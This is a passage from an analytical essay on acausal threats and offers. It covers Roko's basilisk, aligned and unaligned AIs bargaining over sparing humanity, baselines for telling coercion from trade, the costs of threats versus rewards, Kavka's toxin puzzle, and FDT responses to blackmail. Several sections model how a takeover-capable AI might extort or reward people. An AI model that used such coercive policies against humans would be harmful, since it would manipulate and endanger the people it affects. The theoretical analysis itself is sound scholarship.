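One reply is that the makers should ask for less. A single star system is about a 10⁻²⁴ share of the resources within reach, so by the rule above, the AI should hand one over unless it is almost perfectly certain that its makers couldn't tell whether it would. Their inspection of the AI presumably gave them at least some ability to tell.

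Soares answers that the AI can examine what these particular people did, rather than rely on how good human inspectors are in general, and give them a share only if they looked in the right place. If they didn't, a superintelligence with a star's worth of resources at stake could probably become certain enough of that to refuse, which would take evidence as strong as correctly calling about 80 coin tosses in a row. He presents this as a guess and accepts that a small share is easier to get than a large one. It would be easier still if the AI's goals gave it little use for the last few stars.

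The reply is more promising if someone more capable than the makers does the checking. Christopher King's 2023 post *Could Roko’s basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?* considers an AI that humans have aligned with their values. This AI simulates the paperclip-makers that might have taken over instead, and makes real paperclips for those that spare humanity. King calls it Roko's basilisk, but it is a siren, and its target is another AI. The aligned AI can read a paperclip-maker's code far better than any human, so its reward can depend on what the paperclip-maker would do.

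A paperclip-maker that thinks it may be in one of these simulations has a reason to spare humanity, even if it follows CDT. If it follows a logical decision theory and chooses its policy without updating on its observations, it may have a reason to do so even when it is sure it is not in a simulation.

How much humanity could gain this way depends on its chance of building an aligned AI. Suppose that chance is 10%, that the aligned AI would spend a tenth of its universe on paperclips, and that a paperclip-maker takes over in the other 90% of cases. Sparing humanity then gains the paperclip-maker 10% × 10% = 1% of a universe on average, so it should be willing to give up at most about 1.1% of its own universe when it wins. That would be an enormous home for humanity, but far less than half the universe.

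King sees a problem if many kinds of AI accept, because the aligned AI may not have enough of the universe to reward them all. The bargain could still work. If a hundred kinds of AI are equally likely to take over, each can expect only a hundredth of the reward, but each is also only a hundredth as likely to be the one that has to spare humanity. A harder problem is knowing which kinds to simulate and how likely each one is. King also mentions that a paperclip-maker might think it very unlikely that it was in a simulation, or that humans would ever align an AI.

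Soares considers similar schemes and is mostly unpersuaded. Somebody has to compensate the paperclip-maker for whatever it gives up, and other simulators might reward it for building something else. These points make a generous settlement unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. His argument is much stronger against the hope that the AI will reward its makers out of something like gratitude, since nobody in that scenario can tell whether it will.

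A commenter on King's post compared the scheme to "AI deterrence", which Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007. Deterrence usually works by threats, and King's siren could easily become a basilisk by making the simulated AIs worse off for harming humans instead of better off for sparing them.

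## How to tell a threat from an offer

King's aligned AI counts as a siren only because it would otherwise make no paperclips for the AIs it simulates. If it would normally make some for all of them, the same plan of making paperclips only for those that spare humanity would punish the rest by withholding what they would otherwise have received.

A threat is a conditional plan to leave the target worse off than its baseline, and an offer is a conditional plan to leave it better off. The baseline is what would have happened to the target if the influencer had not tried to influence it. The baseline is often hard to identify even when the two are people who meet, and harder in acausal cases, where the influencer may never do anything that looks like intervening.

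The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that threats and offers have the same form. In both, one party will do something if and only if the other acts in a certain way. A robber says "Your money or your life", but a pharmaceutical company could make the same proposal about a life-saving drug. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than her baseline, which is what would normally happen if she made the same choice. Otherwise, it is an offer. The robber's victim would rather pay than be hurt for refusing. People who keep their money aren't normally hurt for it, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent's customer would rather pay than go without a holiday, but people who don't pay normally do go without, so the travel agent is making an offer.

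### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a threat as a declaration that one will respond to another's behaviour by doing what one "would manifestly prefer not to do if the contingency occurred". A householder who says he will shoot a trespasser is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot anyone even if someone did trespass. If he says he will call the police, he is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway.

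The ruler who searches the archives makes a threat in this sense, because by then she would rather not pay for the prisons. If she enjoyed imprisoning idlers, she would do it whatever decision theory she followed, and people who predicted this would be facing something closer to a warning than a threat.

Schelling found promises harder to define. He gives a game in which a promise leaves the person who receives it worse off, so a promise can't be defined as a commitment that the other side welcomes. Suppose Alice moves first and Bob replies. If each does what suits them, Alice gets 5. Bob wants her to make a different move, so he threatens to cut her payoff to 1 if she doesn't. The threat alone would fail, because if she gave way, Bob's best reply would leave her with nothing. He must also promise her 4 for giving way. Alice is glad of the promise once she has given way, but she would have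 been better off if Bob had been unable to make it, because his threat would have failed and she would have kept her 5.

Schelling concluded that threats and promises are best seen as aspects of a single tactic, "selective and conditional self-commitment". His definition of a threat does not distinguish basilisks from sirens, because a siren also does something that it would prefer not to do when the time comes. Telling them apart requires looking at what happens to the target.

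### What normally happens and what ought to happen

Nozick published "Coercion" in 1969, the same year as his paper on Newcomb's problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's simplified version of his account, P coerces Q into not doing A when P aims to stop Q from doing A and tells Q that doing A will have a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it. Q must also find this credible and refrain from A partly to avoid the consequence.

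A basilisk that sends no message does not meet these conditions, even if its targets are frightened. It is closer to what Nozick called deterrence. The teaching notes *Coercion: Nozick* (2026) explain that someone can deter an act by arranging for it to obviously have bad consequences, without telling anyone not to do it.

Nozick's baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events", is easier to apply, but "expected" can mean either what people predict or what they think they are entitled to. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, quotes Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day the owner says that he will not beat the slave tomorrow if and only if the slave now does A. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, since it gives the slave a way to avoid a beating,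 but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat him or own him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so he has received a threat.

Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge, and proposed using them in every case. But people would prefer free electricity, so on his view a company that cuts off customers for not paying would be threatening them. Alan Wertheimer always used a moral baseline, so that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be. Kiener notes that this makes it hard to explain why a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone.

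A target could use a moral baseline even if the influencer has no morals, because the influencer only has to predict what she will refuse as a threat. But she would need to know what a future AI or a distant stranger owes her, and moral philosophy offers little guidance on that.

Harry Frankfurt avoided the question of what is normal by asking what would have happened if the person making the proposal had never intervened. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026) calls this the subtraction baseline. By this standard, a merchant who raises his prices is making a poorer offer rather than a threat, because his customers are worse off than last week but no worse off than if he had never traded with them. Frankfurt made an exception for cases where the recipient depends on the proposer for a necessity and the proposer demands something unfair in return. A dealer who will supply an addict only if the addict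 beats someone up is therefore making a threat, even though he would only be withholding the drug.

### One plan and three baselines

Suppose Bob controls a sluice above Alice's field. Water is worth 100 to her. Bob plans to let it through if she pays him 10, and to keep the sluice shut if she doesn't. Alice therefore ends up with 90 if she pays and 0 if she refuses. Whether Bob is threatening her depends on what the water would have done otherwise:

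| Without Bob's plan | Alice's baseline | If she pays (90) | If she refuses (0) | Bob's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The water would flow | 100 | 10 below | 100 below | a threat |
| No water would flow | 0 | 90 above | no change | an offer |
| The water would flow half the time | 50 | 40 above | 50 below | partly each |

In the first row, Alice faces the same losses as in the Alice-and-Bob version of Roko's argument. In the second row, Bob has dug a channel and is charging for its use. Philosophers call a proposal like the one in the third row a "throffer". It is a threat under the Stanford Encyclopedia's rule, because the outcome Alice likes less is below her baseline.

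In every row, paying leaves Alice 90 better off than refusing. If she considers only the consequences of her next act, she pays each time and needs no baseline. She needs one if she wants a policy of refusing threats and accepting offers. In the first row, she would have been better off if Bob had known that she would never pay, because he would have left the water alone. In the second, that reputation would have left her without the channel. In the third, it would have left her with 50 instead of 90, so she is better off being someone who pays, even though the plan is partly a threat.

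Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives conditions that separate the first row from the third. The extorter can leave the default alone or make a threat, the victim then surrenders or resists, and if she resists, the extorter decides whether to carry out the threat. For this to be extortion:

- surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter;
- surrender must be worse for the victim than the default;
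- carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than not doing so, and worse than the default;
- carrying out the threat must be worse for the victim than the default.

Bob's threat in Roko's argument meets all four conditions. The case in the third row of the table fails the second, because Alice gains by paying. The conditions are precise, but someone applying them must already know what the default is.

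### Baselines without any contact

If Bob did nothing, the water would follow a particular course. An acausal case has at least three candidates for the corresponding baseline, and they lead to different answers about whether a proposal is a threat or an offer.

Comparing the target's outcome with what she would get if the influencer did not exist can misclassify both threats and offers. Suppose an AI cures every disease, which is worth 200 to Alice, but takes 100 from her if she did not pay 10 to help build it. She ends up with 190 if she pays and 100 if she refuses. Without the AI she would have 0, so even its punishment leaves her better off and, on this baseline, it is making her an offer. But it is threatening her, since it could have cured her and left her alone. Conversely, a conqueror who ruins everyone but pays a little to those who helped him leaves even his helpers worse off than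 if he did not exist. On this baseline he is threatening them, although they were responding only to the prospect of a reward.

A better candidate for the baseline is that the influencer exists but ignores the target. The AI would then cure Alice whether or not she had paid, so her baseline is 200. She ends up 10 below that if she pays and 100 below if she refuses, so the plan is a threat. But some agents are dangerous when they ignore people. A paperclip-maker that took no interest in Alice would turn her into paperclips, so its plan to spare those who serve it would count as an offer, though many people would call it a threat. It is also unclear what ignoring the target means for an influencer in an unreachable part of the universe, since it never contacts her and influences her only because its actions depend on its prediction of her choice.

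The third candidate removes that dependence. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggested that the default should be whatever the other party would do if it did not think the recipient could respond to incentives. This works well for simple cases, since a basilisk would then have no reason to punish anyone and a siren would have no reason to reward anyone. But the slave owner's proposal counts as an offer, because he beats the slave anyway, so this baseline does not track what people find morally objectionable.

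The same reader objected that if targets refuse threats and accept offers, an influencer has a reason to make itself sadistic. It would then hurt people for pleasure even if they could not respond, so agreeing to spare those who comply would look like an offer. One could answer that the influencer became sadistic only because it expected targets to respond, so the baseline should be how it would have behaved without the change. To use this answer, a target has to know why the influencer is sadistic, which she may not be able to learn from its present code.

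Another reader objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" is not well defined, because such an agent could behave in any number of ways. It also matters who is assumed to be unresponsive. If only Alice can't respond, a ruler may still imprison her to keep everyone else afraid. Her imprisonment would then be the baseline, so the ruler would not count as threatening her. To avoid this, we have to assume that nobody can be influenced.

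### When the target helps decide whether the influencer exists

Supposing that nobody could be influenced causes trouble if the influencer exists only because it influenced people. Without the threat, for example, too few people might help, and nobody would ever build the AI that cures disease. Then if nobody could be influenced, Alice would have 0, not 200. Her baseline is the same as if the AI did not exist, so the threat of punishment counts as an offer again.

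This conclusion is less absurd than it looks, because Alice is better off in a world where everyone pays under threat and gets the AI than in one where nobody pays. People sometimes vote for taxes on the same grounds, knowing that the state will punish them if they don't pay. But it is hard to accept that a prisoner has received an offer because she would have died without her jailer. Her case counts as a threat again if we take the influencer's existence as given and ask only how its treatment of the target depends on her choice. This convention is reasonable, but a target who follows a logical decision theory may think the AI's existence also depends on her choice.

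In the extreme case, the AI will exist if and only if Alice helps. A basilisk then can't effectively threaten her, because if she refuses, the only agent that would punish her will never exist. It can threaten only people who think others may build it anyway. A siren can still tempt Alice, because her help creates the agent that will reward her.

### What else separates extortion from trade

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on preventing large-scale suffering from threats, starts with two people who each own $10,000. One of them has a button that would destroy all of the other's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Both are better off if he pays than if she presses it, so the essay points out that they are in the same position as two people bargaining over the gains from a trade. It therefore looks to other features of the situation for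 the difference between a threat and a trade.

One way to tell a threat from an offer is to consider what accepting it would encourage others to do. Giving in to extortion encourages more threats, while making a good bargain encourages more trade. In an acausal case, nobody needs to see the person give in, because any agent able to predict him already knows whether he would. Another difference is that people who expect extortion try to make it harder, while people who expect to bargain try to make bargaining easier.

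The victim may also be able to strike back. Suppose he has a button of his own that would destroy $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. The effect is the same as if only she had a button and it destroyed $2,500 of her money and $11,000 of his. She now has five times as much to lose as before. Many acausal targets can't strike back, because they will be dead or out of reach by the time the influencer carries out its threat.

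Other factors include how well each side can predict the other and whether either can credibly commit itself. It is not clear that better prediction favours the victim, since Alice and Bob could read each other's code and that did not settle which of them should give way. A threat that nobody can carry out until long after the conflict is especially hard to make credible, because the extorter can't prove its resolve by doing part of the damage now. Threats also achieve little in a population where nobody gives in and everyone punishes extorters.

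The essay still defines extortion relative to a default, and suggests using what an agent would have done "if you were just maximizing your own utility". By this definition, a law that punishes people for not helping in an emergency is technically extortion, since a pure egoist would not have helped. Most people accept such laws because they expect to benefit from them. The essay suggests that people condemn extortion and accept proportionate retaliation for much the same reason, since the average person loses from extortion and may gain from proportionate retaliation.

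Nesov doubted that there was a default outcome. Someone facing a demand already knows that the world in which nobody made it is not the actual one. He asked why that unreal outcome should matter more than any other, and suggested that "blackmail" may just be the feeling that one shouldn't cooperate, for reasons one can't see. If so, advice not to give in to blackmail leaves the hard part, deciding which demands are blackmail, to intuition.

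One commenter replied that a person wants threateners to choose someone else and traders to choose her. This test is useful because she can apply it without knowing exactly what would have happened otherwise. But it fails for the villagers who flood their valley. Each wants the siren to pay her whatever the others do, yet all of them would be better off if the siren had never come. People also disagree about ordinary cases. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of blackmail. Railway companies in the nineteenth century reportedly fitted uncomfortable benches in third class to sell more second-class tickets. Passengers could see this as a threat of discomfort or an offer of comfort.

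Some conflicts may have no default. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* gives the example of two superpowers in a contest that neither can leave or ignore. In such a contest, extortion is much the same as brinkmanship, in which each side risks disaster to get better terms.

*Extortion and Pascal's wager* applies the distinction to religion, and proposes responding to a god who offers heaven but ignoring one who threatens hell. A commenter objected that hell might be a fact about the universe. If so, someone who describes it is giving a warning in Schelling's sense, and ignoring the warning will not make hell go away. Another commenter thought that eternal bliss and eternal torment are both so important that one should treat them alike. This may be true for someone facing a single choice, but it overlooks that a policy of ignoring threats could affect whether anyone makes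 them.

Nesov is right that a table of payoffs does not show whether something is a threat or an offer. The difference is still more than a feeling, because it depends on what the party would have done with no hope of influencing anyone, which is a fact and often easy to discover. Without that hope, a mugger would have walked past and a grocer would have kept his bread. The distinction is least reliable for influencers whose history or existence depends on the people they influence.

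### Mixed agents and utility-function inverters

An influencer can both reward compliance and punish refusal. Suppose Bob will give Alice 15 if she pays him 10, and will take 100 from her if she doesn't. The reward alone makes paying worthwhile, so she can accept as she would have without the threat. If the reward were only 5, paying would leave her 5 below her baseline. She would pay only to avoid the punishment, so Bob would be extorting 10 from her and returning 5.

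A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it. A utility-function inverter is a basilisk that threatens to reverse its target's utility function and pursue whatever she wants least. An ordinary basilisk might threaten to imprison a target who cares more about forests than about herself, while an inverter would threaten to burn down forests. The inverter needs to know what she values but does not need to reach her, so it can threaten anyone who cares about what happens where it is. The victims may be people or animals that had no part in her decision.

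An agent that hates forests would burn them whether or not anyone could be influenced, so if it agrees to spare some in return for a favour, it is making an offer. An inverter, by contrast, has no such preference and would burn forests only because someone who cares about them refused to comply.

The table compares these agents with an ordinary trading partner. Each agent is assumed to exist, and the baseline is what it would do if it could not influence anyone.

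| Agent | Trigger | Direction from baseline | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basilisk | The target refuses | Down if she refuses; also down, but by less, if she gives in | The target either way; the basilisk too if it has to punish her |
| Siren | The target complies | Up by the reward, though complying may leave her worse off overall; no change if she refuses | The siren pays the reward; the target, and sometimes others, bear the consequences of what she did to earn it |
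| Agent that rewards and punishes | Either choice | Down if she refuses; up if she complies and the reward exceeds the cost of complying | The agent pays whatever she chooses; the target pays to comply or suffers the punishment |
| Utility-function inverter | The target refuses | Down as far as the agent can manage, by the target's own values | The target and whoever or whatever she cares about; the agent pays to do the damage |
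| Ordinary trading partner | The other party does its part | Up for both; no change if there is no deal | Each gives up something that it values less than what it receives |

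## What threats and rewards cost the agent that makes them

A basilisk has to use resources on punishment only when targets refuse, while a siren has to use them on rewards only when targets comply. A basilisk therefore gets what it wants without punishing anyone if every target gives in, but has to punish them all if they all refuse. A siren has to reward every target in the first case and none in the second. Schelling described this difference between threats and promises long before anyone wrote about acausal influence.

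### How many targets comply

Suppose an influencer has many targets and treats them all alike. Let q be the share who comply, and q₀ the share who would have complied anyway. Each complier is worth B to the influencer, punishing one refuser costs c, and rewarding one complier costs r. The average gain per target is then:

- (q − q₀)B − (1 − q)c from a threat;
- (q − q₀)B − qr from a reward.

The influencer gains only from the people whose behaviour it changes, a fraction q − q₀ of the total. But a basilisk must punish everyone who refuses, and a siren must reward everyone who complies, including those who would have complied anyway.

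The table shows the average gain when B is 100, q₀ is 0.1, and punishing and rewarding each cost 20.

| Share who comply | Gain from a threat | Gain from a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (nobody is influenced) | −18 | −2 |
| 0.2 | −6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 78 | 62 |

With these numbers, a threat is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the targets comply, and a reward only if more than an eighth do. If both plans achieve the same compliance rate q, the threat is better when q is greater than c/(c + r), which here is a half. B and q₀ don't affect this comparison because both plans gain equally from the same compliance.

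Threats suit an agent that expects most people to obey, and rewards suit an agent that expects most people to ignore it. Governments fine the few people who don't file a tax return instead of paying everyone who does. Someone who has lost a cat offers a reward to whoever finds it, and threatening the whole neighbourhood wouldn't work.

Researchers who model public incentives use similar arithmetic. In both *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) and *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025), an institution that knows how many people are cooperating can reward all the cooperators or punish all the defectors, whichever is cheaper. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (2021) found that rewards cost less than punishments when the incentive is small and more when it is large, presumably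 because a larger incentive leaves more cooperators to reward and fewer defectors to punish.

An influencer that reads the archives could use the same mixed policy, rewarding helpers if fewer than half of its targets helped and punishing refusers otherwise. With the costs above, it would never spend more than 10 per target.

Punishing and rewarding need not cost the same. It cost Bob 1 to punish Alice and 4 to reward her, so if he dealt with many people like Alice, he would do better with threats than with rewards once more than a fifth of them complied. For a benevolent AI, punishing costs more than rewarding, because it counts the suffering it inflicts as part of c, and the benefit to the people it rewards offsets some of r. If c is 100 and r is 20, threats are better only when more than five in six people comply.

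The formulas also assume that the influencer can't choose its targets. If it could predict each person's response separately, a basilisk would threaten only people who would give in, and never have to punish anyone. A siren could avoid rewarding people who would have helped anyway, but it would still have to reward everyone it persuaded. Accurate prediction therefore helps basilisks more, unless it leads targets to adopt a policy of refusing.

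### How large to make a threat or reward

If a siren promises a larger reward than it needs to, it has to give the excess to everyone who complies. Schelling observed that an excessive threat is usually superfluous but no extra burden to the threatener, because people who would give in to a small threat also give in to a large one, and nobody has to carry out either. This may be one reason imagined basilisks tend to threaten punishments as extreme as eternal torture. *Making an Example* (2020), a study of how cooperation evolves, also found that signalling a threat can reduce defection without anyone having to punish.

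Large threats harm the influencer when something goes wrong. The target may not have heard the threat, or may want something quite different from what the influencer assumed. Schelling showed that an influencer worried about this can do better by threatening only a chance of punishment.

In his example, a target who complies gets 0. If she refuses, she gets 1 if she goes unpunished and loses X if she is punished. The influencer gains 1 if she complies and loses Y if it punishes her. Let P be the probability that a target refuses regardless of the threat, and let π be the probability that the influencer punishes a refusal. The threat deters all other targets if π is greater than 1/(1 + X), and the influencer's average gain is then 1 − P − PπY.

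Suppose that X is 9, Y is 20 and P is 0.1. An influencer that punishes every refusal loses 1.1 on average. If it punishes just over one refusal in ten, it gains about 0.7, and the threat works on exactly the same people. Threatening a certain but much milder punishment would achieve the same thing. Schelling's example assumes that the size of the threat has no effect on P, but if some people are harder to frighten than others, a larger threat will persuade more of them.

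Schelling also considered threats that hurt people who comply. A watchdog trained to bite intruders may bite passers-by, and a ruler with incomplete archives will imprison some people who did help her. Each mistaken imprisonment uses as many of her resources as an intended one. These mistakes also weaken the threat, since helping no longer guarantees safety.

### Costs that the formulas leave out

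Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, distinguishes deterrence, which stops people from doing something, from compellence, which gets them to do something. Threats and promises can serve either purpose, but Slantchev thinks that in practice threats are better for deterrence and promises for compellence. One advantage of a promise is that people who expect a reward will come forward with evidence of what they did. Most basilisks and sirens want people to help them, which is compellence. A siren's helpers would keep evidence of their help, while a basilisk would have to track down people who had good reason to hide.

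Threats can also affect how others treat the influencer. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that an agent that makes threats shows itself to be uncooperative and loses the chance to trade with its target, though it may benefit if others fear it more. The essay tentatively concludes that the overall effect is usually bad for the threatener.

Under EDT or a logical decision theory, threats may have another disadvantage for the agent that makes them. If other agents reason as the influencer does, its decision to threaten them makes it more likely that they will threaten it. An updateless agent might also ignore that it is the stronger party. If it was originally as likely to be the victim as the threatener, it may do best to give up extortion altogether, even where it would profit. The same correlation favors giving rewards, because an agent that gives them has reason to expect rewards from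 others.

### Following through

All of these calculations assume that the influencer will punish or reward the target when the time comes. Like Bob, an influencer that follows CDT will do neither, because it would then lose c or r and gain nothing in return, unless it has another reason to follow through, such as protecting its reputation. If targets can predict this, they act as if the influencer had made no plan, so q equals q₀ and the influencer gains nothing.

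The influencer might solve this by binding itself. Slantchev describes several ways states do this, such as building a machine that retaliates automatically, handing the decision to someone less tempted to back down, or removing any means of retreat. The commitment only works if the other side knows about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device that would be a perfect deterrent, but doesn't tell the Americans. Automatic machinery can also go off by accident.

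Roko's AI would not yet exist when its targets chose, so it could not commit itself in advance to carrying out its threat. Its builders could design it to follow through. If they didn't, it would need a reason to carry out the threat when the time came.

### Kavka's toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar difficulty in 1983. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He can read her intentions perfectly and will pay in the morning, so by the afternoon she would already have the money and be free to pour the toxin away.

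Mele (2021) explains in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that the agent in Kavka's toxin puzzle seems to have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin and no reason to drink it. Kavka concluded that she can't win the money offered for intending to drink, because she knows she will have no reason to drink when the afternoon comes, and she can't intend to do something she knows she won't do.

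The woman is in the influencer's position, because she benefits from being the kind of person who will do something that brings her no further benefit. Drinking the toxin is more like giving a reward than inflicting a punishment, since she has to do it only if her plan has worked.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argued that she should drink it. She would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into her mouth, if that were the only way to convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink would get her the same million without the uncomfortable night. Gauthier thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

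### Why promises might bind and threats might not

Gauthier thought that some useful commitments were not rational to carry out. His test was whether an agent who carries out her commitment will be better off than if she had never made it. The woman passes, since she is better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than with neither.

In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer promises to help with his neighbour's harvest if the neighbour first helps with his. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he has nothing to fear from breaking his word. Still, if he keeps it, he will be better off than if he had made no promise and harvested alone.

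A failed threat does not pass the test. Suppose the farmer threatens to stop maintaining the lane he shares with his neighbour unless the neighbour does his part, and the neighbour stops doing so anyway. If the farmer now lets the lane fall into ruin, he will be worse off than if he had said nothing and maintained it alone.

By Gauthier's test, Bob can likewise be a siren but not a basilisk. If Alice pays him 10 in the hope of a reward that costs him 4, he is still 6 ahead after keeping his promise. If he threatens her and she refuses, punishing her leaves him 1 worse off than if he had never made the threat.

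Here Gauthier changed his mind. He had earlier defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that carrying out a threat is rational if making it was a good bet at the time. The new test also rules out some promises. If someone's help might turn out to be worth less to a siren than the reward it offers, the siren can't sincerely promise to give the reward regardless.

Gauthier allowed an exception for policies. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may lose from one price war and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. In the first table, a basilisk that 90% of targets obey gains 78 per target even after punishing the rest, so it could rationally punish them under such a policy. Gauthier excluded only "apocalyptic" threats, which would lose the agent more when carried out than the whole policy had gained.

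MacIntosh (2022), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that none of this gives an agent a reason to follow through. Being disposed to keep promises helps the farmer only until his neighbour has helped him. After that, the most useful disposition is to break them, so by Gauthier's own standard the farmer should change his disposition. The same problem arises with threats. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem, and because other people can foresee it, they will believe neither the promise nor the threat.

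MacIntosh's solution is for the agent to change what it wants. The farmer must come to care more about keeping his word than about saving a week's work, and a state that hopes to deter an attack must come to want to retaliate. Such a change would make both commitments rational, but it would also turn a basilisk into an agent that wants to punish people. And an influencer that does not exist until after its targets have chosen can't change its wants in time to affect their choices, unless it would still have a reason to change them after those choices were made.

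### The answer from logical decision theories

A logical decision theory could give an influencer a reason to follow through, because an influencer that follows such a theory also considers how its policy affects what targets expect. If it would abandon the policy after they had chosen, anyone who could predict it accurately would have known that beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. The essay *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes this as a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

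An influencer that follows FDT can therefore use the formulas at the start of this section to choose its policy. It punishes or rewards as the policy dictates if the policy had a positive expected value and no other policy had a higher one. This rule treats threats and promises alike, and it can require an agent to follow through when Gauthier's test would not. Suppose a single threat has a 99% chance of gaining 100 and a 1% chance of failing, in which case the agent loses 5,000 by carrying it out. Its expected value is 99 − 50 = 49. If making the threat was the best policy and it fails, an FDT agent carries it out and loses 5,000, whereas Gauthier would call the threat apocalyptic and refuse to carry it out.

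Many philosophers would see this as a good reason to reject FDT. *On Functional Decision Theory* calls FDT's recommendations "insane" in several cases, including Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Anyone who agrees will also think an influencer should not follow through on a threat or reward.

### Believed but not acting

In his August 2014 Reddit comment on Roko's basilisk, Yudkowsky raised an objection that applies even if the influencer follows a logical decision theory. The influencer does best if people believe the threat and it then punishes nobody, because it gets their help without spending resources on punishment. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player convinces the other that she will cooperate only if he does, and then defects. An influencer therefore has a reason to follow through only if its targets could tell that it was bluffing.

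The toxin puzzle works the same way if the billionaire's mind-reading is imperfect. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024) replaces the mind-reading with a lie detector that makes mistakes, and reports current estimates that real ones are 70% to 80% accurate. At 75%, a woman who sincerely intends to drink the toxin has a 75% chance of winning the million dollars, and a bluffer has a 25% chance. Sincerity raises her expected winnings by $500,000, so it is worthwhile if she would accept a day's illness for that amount. If the detector were no better than a coin toss, she would gain nothing by being sincere.

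Let q be the share of targets who comply when an influencer will follow through, and let g be q minus the share who comply when it is bluffing. A basilisk does better to follow through only if gB is greater than (1 − q)c, and a siren only if gB is greater than qr. The table uses the same values of B, c and r as before.

| Share who comply if it is sincere | Smallest g at which a basilisk should follow through | Smallest g at which a siren should follow through |
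|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 2 percentage points | 18 percentage points |

The objection applies to sirens as well, but not always with the same force. A siren that persuades nearly everyone owes nearly everyone a reward, so it has a strong incentive to break its promise, while a basilisk that nearly everyone obeys has few people to punish and saves little by bluffing. When compliance is low, the basilisk has more to gain from a bluff than the siren does. If targets can't tell at all whether an agent will follow through, g is zero and neither agent should. Soares's paperclip-maker is a siren in this position.

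The target of a threat also has less reason than the target of an offer to find out what the agent will do. Yudkowsky pointed out that two players in a prisoner's dilemma both benefit if they can understand each other well enough to cooperate. He asked why anyone would make the same effort to understand a blackmailer, when success would only give the blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats. A siren's target does have a reason to make the effort. If she can verify that the siren will deliver the reward, she can accept a good bargain that she would otherwise have to refuse. The siren gains from her help, so it also wants her to be able to check.

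This makes honest sirens more plausible than sincere basilisks, but only where the target can check whether the siren will pay and insists on doing so. People who hope for a fortune may believe in it too readily. If they would help based only on a guess, the siren doesn't need to pay them.

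## How different decision theories respond to threats and rewards

Whether a target complies also depends on her decision theory. The theories differ most plainly on a threat that has already reached her. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes one such case, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail.

A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect. The target learns by letter that the program is running.

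A CDT target pays because paying prevents a much larger loss. An EDT target also pays because, once she has the letter, refusing would be evidence that she will suffer that loss. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she sends the letter to both targets. Before receiving it, either target would have paid for a way to commit herself to refusing.

An FDT target refuses because she treats the blackmailer's prediction as depending on the same decision function as her own act. If that function outputs "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and never starts the program, so she is never blackmailed. She therefore loses nothing by refusing, whereas she would lose $1,000 by paying.

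If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, someone who would refuse never receives the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. The FDT target therefore refuses even after the letter arrives, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she will lose the million. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

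### How accurate the influencer has to be

Suppose, as with Alice and Bob, that the target loses 10 by complying and 100 if she is punished. The influencer threatens only people it predicts will give in, and its prediction about each person is right with probability a.

If the influencer predicts correctly with probability a, a target whose policy is to give in receives a threat with probability a and then loses 10, so her policy is worth −10a. A target whose policy is to refuse receives a threat only if the influencer misjudges her, and then loses 100, so her policy is worth −100(1 − a). The two policies are equally good when a is 100/110, or about 0.91. An FDT target refuses if the influencer is more accurate than that and gives in if it is less accurate. CDT and EDT targets who have received the threat give in regardless of the influencer's accuracy, because they are choosing between losing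 10 and losing 100.

More generally, if the target loses c by complying and P by being punished, refusing is better when the influencer's accuracy, a, is greater than P/(P + c). A harsher punishment raises this threshold. If the target would lose 10,000 instead of 100, she should refuse only if the influencer predicts her correctly more than 99.9% of the time. An FDT target is therefore safest from influencers that predict her accurately, and a less accurate one can still extort her by threatening a severe enough punishment.

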